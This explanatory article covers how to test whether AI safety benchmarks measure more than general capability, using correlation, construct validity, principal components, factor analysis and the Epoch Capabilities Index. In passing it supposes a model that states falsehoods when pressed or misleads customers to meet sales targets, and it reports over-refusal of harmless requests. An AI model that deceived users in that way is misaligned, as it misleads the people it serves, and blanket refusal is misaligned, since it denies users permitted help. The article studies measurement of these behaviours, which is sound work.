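# Testing Whether a New AI Evaluation Measures Something Beyond General Capability

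## What it means for a test to measure something distinct

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking a model's answers. The marks add up to a score, usually the percentage of items the model got right. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and that its score on one set of mathematics problems matters only as evidence of that. The construct is the property the score is supposed to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or honesty. The panel is the set of models whose scores researchers compare.

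Scores on most benchmarks are correlated. A model that does well on science questions also tends to do well on coding and reading comprehension, so researchers can summarize its results in a single capability score. If a new benchmark for something else, such as safety or reliability, ranks models in the same order as the capability score, it may just be measuring capability. Researchers have found that scores on many safety benchmarks track capability.

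A "truthfulness" test might ask 100 questions on which many people hold a false belief, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, and count the correct answers. Suppose one model knows 90 of the answers and scores 90. It also readily states falsehoods when a user presses it to, but nobody does so during the test. Another model knows 60 of the answers, admits that it does not know the rest, and scores 60. The test ranks the two models correctly by knowledge but in the wrong order by honesty. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on more encyclopaedias, without changing how readily it misleads.

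*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that when a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, its developers test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores so that ignorance does not count as failure. In the example, both models would then have perfect marks on the questions whose answers they knew. The 30-point gap came entirely from differences in knowledge, and the questions gave neither model an incentive to mislead.

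### Correlation

The usual way to check whether two scores rise and fall together is to compute their correlation. The table below gives invented scores for five models on a capability measure and three candidate truthfulness tests.

| Model | Capability | Test P | Test Q | Test R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 94 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 60 | 74 |
| C | 50 | 54 | 54 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
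| E | 80 | 94 | 50 | 68 |
| Pearson correlation with capability | | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.00 |
| Spearman correlation with capability | | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Pearson's correlation starts from each model's distance from the panel average on both scores. Multiply the two distances for each model, add up the products, and divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

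For Test P, the products add up to 1,400 and the divisor is √(2,000 × 1,336), or about 1,635, which gives a correlation of 0.86. It is below 1 because Pearson's formula gives 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line, and Test P's scores barely change from model A to model D, then rise sharply at E.

Spearman's correlation replaces every score with its rank and then applies the same formula. When no two models tie, this simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Test P ranks the models exactly as capability does, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. For Test Q the differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the squares add up to 40 and ρ is 1 − 240/120, or −1. For Test R the squares add up to 20, so ρ is 0. The capability correlation is the Spearman correlation between a safety score and the capability score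 across a panel.

Test Q ranks every pair of models in the opposite order from capability. Once we know that more capable models do worse on it, we can work out its ranking from the capability scores without running the test. Its ranking therefore adds no further information, and neither does Test P's. Only Test R produces an order that can't be derived from capability. The spacing of the scores may still carry information that ranks leave out. On Test Q, for example, model A scores 34 points higher than model B.

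For this reason Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ignore the sign of a correlation when deciding which construct a benchmark belongs to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and one of their cases is much like Test Q. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark, the model reads descriptions of people and predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ by race and sex. It has a strong negative correlation with scores on knowledge benchmarks, stronger than its correlation with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real patterns of inequality may show larger gaps and so score worse.

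### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades earlier with tests of intelligence and personality. In 1955, the standard account was that a test is valid because it predicts some criterion, as an aptitude test predicts success in a job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with attributes that have no adequate criterion, such as anxiety-proneness, which nobody can observe directly and check the test against. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and argued that the case for a test of a construct has to come from a whole pattern of evidence.

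Their worked example begins with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. It correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, as we would expect if it measures anxiety. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, which makes it fairly safe to reject ambition as the explanation. For the truthfulness test, the rival explanation is knowledge, and the evidence against it would be a near-zero correlation with a plain quiz of facts.

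Cronbach and Meehl accepted some overlap between a test and other variables. Designers of intelligence tests chose items partly because older children did better on them, so some correlation with age was expected. But an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils "would surely be suspect". The same holds for capability. A model has to understand a question before it can answer honestly, so a moderate correlation between an honesty evaluation and capability is not a problem.

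Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring one construct agree. Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other constructs, and failing this requirement is enough to invalidate a test. Their classic example was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike had compared in 1936 with a test of "mental alertness" from the same university. Both had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social intelligence parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated about as strongly, or more strongly, with the mental alertness parts that used a different kind of task, at 0.29 to 0.40. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data failed totally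 to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is a recent parallel. In one item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that, ignoring signs, the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because the accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

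The 1959 article also addresses the method of testing. Any test score reflects both the trait and the method, so two tests may correlate merely because both are multiple-choice. Desai and colleagues found this in AI benchmarks too. A multiple-choice benchmark of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with refusal benchmarks in which models write free answers that another model grades. When they sorted benchmarks into three answer formats, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared construct did. Some of the apparent capability in a safety score could therefore be skill at a format, and a low correlation could result from a difference in format alone.

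Discriminant validity guards against what psychologists call the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two names must stand for two things. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels that researchers have attached to the same sort of questionnaire item, such as "I finish whatever I begin". A truthfulness benchmark that only measures knowledge is an example in AI. The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two tests with the same name measure the same thing. Two "honesty" benchmarks, one on popular myths and one on lying under pressure, may well be an example.

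To catch a jangle, *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends stating which outside criteria should correlate differently with the two measures, then testing whether they do. For instance, if a truthfulness score is more than a quiz score, it should be better than a quiz score at predicting how often a model with a sales target makes false claims to a customer.

That last comparison is close to the idea of incremental validity, which the psychologist Lee Sechrest introduced in 1963. As Hunsley and Meyer (2003) recount in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, Sechrest argued that a test meant for practical use must improve not just on chance but on predictions from information that people collect anyway. For a clinician, that information includes at least a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. Sechrest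 also suggested that the test should improve on simpler and cheaper tests. For a new AI benchmark, the information already available is the capability score.

Researchers usually check this by regression, entering the old information first and the new score afterwards. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study by Watkins and Glutting, who predicted pupils' achievement in reading and mathematics from an intelligence test with several parts. Each pupil's average across the parts, entered first, predicted achievement. Adding how widely the part scores varied around that average did not significantly improve the prediction. Adding the shape of the profile, meaning which parts were high and which were low, significantly improved it.

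### Three questions that people run together

A developer who says that a new safety score "measures something beyond capability" may mean that the score differs from capability, that it predicts something, or that what it predicts is safety. Each claim needs different evidence, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Difference from capability is the easiest property to show and the least informative. A score drawn at random for each model would have about zero correlation with capability, like Test R, and would pass any discriminant check. So would a real test so noisy that it ranks the models differently on every run. A low correlation rules out capability as the explanation for the score, but it doesn't show what the test measures, or whether it measures anything.

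Testing whether a new score helps with prediction requires an outcome measured outside the test, such as the rate at which a deployed model leaks private data, and evidence that the score improves a forecast that already includes capability. Hunsley and Meyer report a warning from Anne Anastasi, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, that even a valid test is likely to improve prediction only slightly when the outcome is very rare. Many of the failures that safety researchers worry about most are rare, so a small improvement in predicting them is weak evidence against a test.

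A score can be unrelated to capability and predict something else well, yet have nothing to do with safety. For example, the average length of a model's answers might be unrelated to capability and would predict users' bills very well. Refusal scores are a more serious case. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on refusal benchmarks tend to score badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which measure whether a model also turns away harmless requests. A buyer can therefore learn something real about a model's behaviour from its refusal score without knowing how much of the score reflects good judgement and how much reflects blanket caution.

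Even a score that clearly concerns harm may measure it only indirectly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of proxies in which an abstract notion of safety becomes a set of prompts, the prompts yield outputs, and the outputs become a number. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates are similar, but the second kind of request is almost three times as common in real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests not refused by how often such requests occur, and estimated exposure at about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

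A test can also do well on the third question and poorly on the first. For example, a test of whether a model gives correct drug doses will probably track general knowledge closely. A high correlation with capability would show that the test adds little to a ranking of models, but wrong doses would still injure patients.

### How often benchmark authors offer evidence

Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Using a common questionnaire, 29 expert reviewers coded the articles and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, because the question was whether authors assessed their own benchmark's validity, and a suggestion that the design better captures users' intentions could count. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of benchmarks for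 similar properties, which is roughly a convergent check, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The questionnaire did not ask about comparisons with benchmarks for a different property, which would show whether a truthfulness test was really measuring general knowledge. The coding was also somewhat noisy, with moderate agreement on the 46 articles that two reviewers read (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

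Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They did not count validity evidence directly, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 53.4%, and they ask readers to treat their exact counts as signs of a trend. The closest equivalent is the 38% of benchmarks that based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. About 81% covered only risks already known and specified in advance. 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of answers that pass or fail, which counts a rude reply and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

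## How a general capability score is computed

Researchers compute a capability score from a table of results with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Three methods are common. Principal component analysis takes a weighted sum of each model's scores. Factor analysis is meant to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. A logistic equation puts a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale.

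### Principal components

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the first method to score 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short passages) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). A smaller, invented table with five models and three benchmarks shows the steps.

| Model | Science | Coding | Reading | Capability score |
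|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 81 | −2.02 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 83 | −1.65 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 89 | 0.76 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 87 | 1.65 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 85 | 1.27 |

Coding scores run from 10 to 70 and reading scores only from 81 to 89, so a plain sum would mostly reflect coding. Standardizing removes this difference in spread by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Model E's 70 in science becomes (70 − 50)/14.1, or 1.41. Its 55 in coding becomes 0.71, and its 85 in reading, which is average, becomes 0.

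The next step is to find one weight per benchmark. The first principal component is the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted sums as widely as possible, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The weights depend only on the correlations between benchmarks. Here science and coding correlate at 0.8, and reading correlates with each of them at 0.6. If R is the table of these correlations and w the list of weights, the weights satisfy

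R w = λ w

where λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the resulting capability scores. The equation has three solutions, and the one with the largest λ is the first component. It gives science and coding a weight of 0.60 each and reading 0.54, with λ = 2.34.

Projecting a model onto the component means taking the weighted sum of its standardized scores. For model E that is 0.60 × 1.41 + 0.60 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 0 = 1.27. Reading gets slightly less weight because it correlates less strongly with the other two. Here the weights are so similar that a plain average of the standardized scores would rank the models in the same order. Some composite leaderboards use hand-chosen weights instead.

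A score of zero is the panel's average, and scores have meaning only within the panel. In Ren and colleagues' panel, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Adding other models to the panel would change both scores.

### What "70% of the variance" means

Three standardized columns have a total variance of 3, so the first component in the example accounts for 2.34/3, or 78%, of the variance. Ren and colleagues reported 70.8% for their chat models and 78.3% for a separate panel of 27 base models, which have not been trained as assistants. These percentages mostly reflect the average correlation between benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

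To see why, suppose that k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r. No benchmark stands out, so they all get the same weight. Each row of the correlation table holds one 1 and k − 1 copies of r, so multiplying the table by equal weights scales them by 1 + (k − 1)r. That is the eigenvalue, and dividing it by the total variance k gives

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The 12 benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had a mean correlation of 0.675 across the chat models. The formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%, which is within one percentage point of the reported share. Applied in reverse to the 78.3% share for base models, the formula gives a mean correlation of about 0.76.

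The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. Two benchmarks that correlate at only 0.40 would also give 70%.

A first component that explains 70% of the variance also doesn't rule out a second ability. If six mathematics benchmarks and six language benchmarks correlate at 0.90 within each group and 0.4875 between groups, the average over all pairs is again 0.675. The first component still explains 70.2% of the variance, but a second component, which contrasts mathematics with language, explains 21%. If all 12 benchmarks correlated equally at 0.675, the second component would explain under 3%. Checking for a second ability therefore requires examining the remaining components too.

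### Common factors

A principal component is a sum of the scores themselves, so it includes whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, such as its answer format, its odd questions and plain chance. The common-factor model splits every standardized score into two parts:

score on benchmark j = (loading of j) × factor + specific part of j

The factor is a property of the AI model that affects its scores on all the benchmarks. A loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor. The specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so two benchmarks can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

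For the invented table, this determines the loadings. Science and coding must each load at 0.894, because 0.894 × 0.894 is 0.8, and reading must load at 0.671, because 0.894 × 0.671 is 0.6. A benchmark's squared loading is the fraction of its variance shared with the others, which is 80% for science and coding and 45% for reading. The average is 68%, ten percentage points below the principal component's share. The gap is widest for reading, which correlates at 0.82 with the component but 0.67 with the factor, because the component includes some of the variance specific to reading.

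The two methods give closer results as the number of benchmarks grows. When all correlations equal r, the factor's share is exactly r, and the component's share exceeds it by (1 − r)/k. At r = 0.675, the excess is 11 points with three benchmarks and 3 points with twelve. The choice of method will rarely matter much for ranking models on a dozen benchmarks, but it matters more for measuring how much a particular benchmark shares with the rest. With the factor model, analysts have to estimate an AI model's position on the factor, because the equation has more unknowns than scores and can't be solved exactly.

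When there are two or more factors, the loadings are also ambiguous. For example, if every mathematics benchmark loads 0.7 on a first factor and 0.4 on a second, and every coding benchmark loads 0.7 and −0.4, the result looks like general ability plus a tilt towards mathematics or coding. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.78 and 0.21 for mathematics and 0.21 and 0.78 for coding, which looks like two separate abilities and no general one. Both versions imply the same correlations, 0.65 within a subject and 0.33 between subjects, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

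Analysts usually pick the rotation that gives each benchmark one large loading and several small ones, because the resulting factors are easiest to name. Varimax, the best-known method, keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread a general factor across the specialized ones. Oblique methods let the factors correlate, and a strong correlation between them suggests that they share a general factor. A report that "no general factor emerged" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rotation.

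### How many factors to keep

A table with 12 benchmarks yields 12 components, and most of them are noise. Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule keeps only the components with an eigenvalue above 1. Each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. The eigenvalues in the invented table are 2.34, 0.46 and 0.20, so the rule keeps only the first component. The rule can also keep noise, because eigenvalues always average exactly 1 and even a table of random numbers will have some above that.

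In Raymond Cattell's scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the ones before the line flattens out. This works when the line has one sharp bend, but two people can disagree about where a gentle bend is.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those that chance would produce. A computer fills many tables of the same shape as the real one with random numbers and records their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue exceeds the typical first eigenvalue of the random tables, then compares the second eigenvalues, and so on. The random eigenvalues depend heavily on the panel's size. For n models and k benchmarks, the largest is roughly (1 + √(k/n))², or about 2.8 for 26 models and 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' first eigenvalue is 8.5 (70.8% of 12), well above that threshold.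 A second eigenvalue of 1.3 would pass Kaiser's rule but fail parallel analysis.

That failure would not prove that the second factor was noise. The 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 8.5 leaves only 3.5 for the other eleven. The random tables have no dominant first factor, so their later eigenvalues share a larger total, which makes it harder for a small but real second factor to pass the test. This happens with highly correlated data such as AI benchmark scores.

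### A logistic scale for models and benchmarks

Both methods so far need a full table, and real tables are mostly empty. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model does well on them, and nobody goes back to run new ones on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about 19% of the cells. Their work, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and the research organization Epoch AI, assumes that every score follows one equation:

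score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The equation adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams, by treating a whole benchmark as the unit instead of a single question.

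The equation handles missing scores by linking models through chains of shared benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and all slopes are 1. Model X scores 73% on it, which puts X's capability at 1. Model Y scores 88%, which puts Y at 2. Y also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3. Model Z takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, which puts Z at 3. Z is therefore two units above X, even though they share no benchmark and Z's raw score is lower.

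With hundreds of scores, the chains conflict, so a computer searches for the values that fit best overall. Ho and colleagues minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because the estimate for a model with few links to the others can be almost anything.

The equation alone does not fix the scale. Its predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, a set of pronoun puzzles called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

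The Epoch Capabilities Index is the regularly updated version, and it currently includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the computation now sets the average difficulty to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On this scale, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 sharply but gives little information about models far above or below, while WeirdML separates models more weakly over a wider range.

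Emilia Álvarez and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry announced a new fitting method on November 4, 2026. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The published score is the mean of the range. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

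These intervals can be wide. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, before the change, the 90% interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small open model from 2023, was 33 to 72. The intervals were narrower for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 (159 to 166), and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 (159 to 165).

### What the choices change

The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking under every method. If the reading benchmark is entered twice in the invented table, as if two groups had published nearly identical tests, the first component gives reading more than twice the weight of science. Model C, which has the highest reading score, rises to 1.47 and model E drops to 1.02, so the two swap places. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight even though the models haven't changed.

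Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to recompute a model's score from benchmarks in one subject while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An index with more coding benchmarks could have had a different leader, and neither mix of benchmarks is the correct one.

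Selective reporting and training for particular tests could also distort the score. To check for this, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks released since 2024 into those that major developers had reported publicly and those they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. Random splits often produced differences of that size, so the result is weak evidence either way.

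Missing scores cause different problems for each method. The simplest way to complete a table for principal components is to drop every model or benchmark with a missing score, but this may leave very little data. Another is to fill each gap with the column average. If model D's coding score were missing, this would cut D's capability score from 1.65 to about 0.8, and E would replace D in first place. Using averages also weakens the correlations and makes the general factor look smaller. Predicting each missing score from the model's other scores has the opposite effect, because the predicted scores fit the general pattern better than real ones would.

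The logistic method doesn't require invented values, but it assumes that the missing scores would have followed the same curves. This assumption is doubtful when developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike.

Standardizing columns is a particular problem when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that most models score near the top. In the invented table, two points in reading count as much as 15 points in coding. If reading is almost saturated, those two points may come from a few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key. The first component gives a noisy column less weight, but the weight is rarely zero.

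On the logistic curve, going from 97% to 99% takes about as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 75%, so small errors near the top could greatly change a model's capability score. Ho and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by measuring misfit in raw score, which treats a two-point error as small anywhere on the curve. Saturated benchmarks therefore have little influence on the ranking of strong models. The current index also includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. At the low end of the curve, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

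### A scale without natural units

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. A degree is the same size anywhere on a thermometer because temperature obeys physical laws that we can check. The distances between models on the index come from choosing a logistic curve and assuming that, apart from a shift and a stretch, it has the same shape for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

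Ho and colleagues' checks support the essay on this point. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. We cannot tell from the scores which curve is right, and different curves imply different distances.

One reply is that the scale agrees with an outside measure. The evaluation organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that the score captures something broader than any one benchmark. It is weaker evidence about the score's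 units, because the relationship is with the logarithm of the horizon, and the data don't determine whether capability corresponds to the horizon or to its logarithm.

The choice of scale greatly affects how large an advance appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that single release was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On the Epoch index, the score rose from 150 to 155.

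The same objection applies to claims about the pace of progress. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The essay suggests that newer benchmarks may explain at least part of the acceleration. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and time horizons, which are not part of the index, also began growing faster around then. But METR's tasks may have the same flaw, since its longer tasks probably separate models more sharply than its short ones.

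Stretching the scale of the capability score doesn't change its Spearman correlation with a safety test, because Spearman's formula uses only ranks. It can change the results of regressions that treat capability as a quantity, which is only valid if a one-point gap represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. Even ranks depend on which benchmarks went into the score, so a safety test could correlate strongly with a capability score built mostly from knowledge questions and weakly with one built mostly from coding.

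## How many abilities benchmark suites reveal

A single capability score is a good summary only if one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. If there are several dimensions, a new safety score could be unrelated to overall capability and still measure only some narrower ability, such as reading images. Researchers have used factor analysis to count the dimensions, and their answers range from one to eight.

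### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models, with 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. The Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its number of factors, indicated three factors. These were comprehension (33% of the variance), which included tasks such as summarizing news articles; language modelling (31%), which involved predicting the next word of a text; and reasoning (17%), which covered mathematics and abstract patterns.

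Two tests that people usually class as safety benchmarks fell under reasoning. BBQ, the bias benchmark, had a loading of 1.01 on that factor, and TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, had one of 1.03. (Loadings can exceed 1 when the factors correlate with each other, as they did here.)

The result was fragile because it was based on so few AI models. RMSEA, which measures the gap between the correlations a factor model predicts and those observed, was 0.26, and psychologists usually want 0.10 or less. A second analysis used Bayesian methods, which work better with small samples, and found three similar factors.

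In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reached a different answer with a much larger panel. As Kearns recounts, they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state in advance which tests depend on which abilities and then check whether the data fit. They first tried abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The version that fit had a general factor behind all the tests, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

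### Larger and newer panels

Most recent analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

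*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) introduces WILD, a dataset built by running 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The researchers ran every model on every task in the same software, so no scores were missing. The first component explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis retained up to three components.

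The smaller components seem to contain real information. Krumdick and colleagues used a model's answers to a few questions to predict its scores on other tasks. With 16 questions, a one-dimensional and a three-dimensional method were about equally accurate. With 128, the three-dimensional method was more accurate on every task. Their main analysis excludes models that reason at length before answering, so it may understate how much current models differ.

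Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, between 0.19 and 0.30. The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and agentic work, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

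The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The pattern is plausible because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but the statistics alone barely support it.

Another analysis by Epoch AI compares benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This difference is small. If mathematics tests measured a clearly separate ability, they would correlate much more strongly with each other than with coding tests. Based on the squared correlations, two benchmarks share about 62% of the variation in their rankings if they are in the same category and 46% if they aren't.

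Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reported the highest count. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, from classifying film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions, and kept eight factors. They used language models to name each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include "general language understanding", "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgement". The last would interest safety researchers most, but its largest loading was only 0.38, on a test of recognizing toxic comments, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task.

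The table sets these results beside those of Kearns, who analysed 19 reasoning tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first factor or component | Rule for keeping factors | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, after rotation | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Fit of a model chosen in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Parallel analysis | 1 |
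| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Almost 70% | Parallel analysis | Up to 3 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Not comparable | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | At least 73% | Parallel analysis | 5 |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap between one factor and eight comes from the rule for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and also wanted the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is very lenient when there are nearly as many tasks as models. If one general ability gave all 44 tasks a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and nothing else connected them, chance would still push about seven more eigenvalues above 1 in a sample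 of 60 models. The rule would then keep eight factors instead of one.

This doesn't prove that Maimon and colleagues' eight factors are noise. When they removed 30% of the models at random and repeated the analysis, every factor reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. But the remaining 70% were the same models, with many of the same chance correlations. In a harder test, they used factors from 48 earlier models to reconstruct model scores. The average squared error was 0.10 for those 48 models and 0.32 to 0.42 for newer ones. Some increase is normal, since the factors came from the earlier models.

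They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. Like the rotations described earlier, this assumption can spread a general ability across several specialized factors, so finding eight such factors is compatible with a strong general factor.

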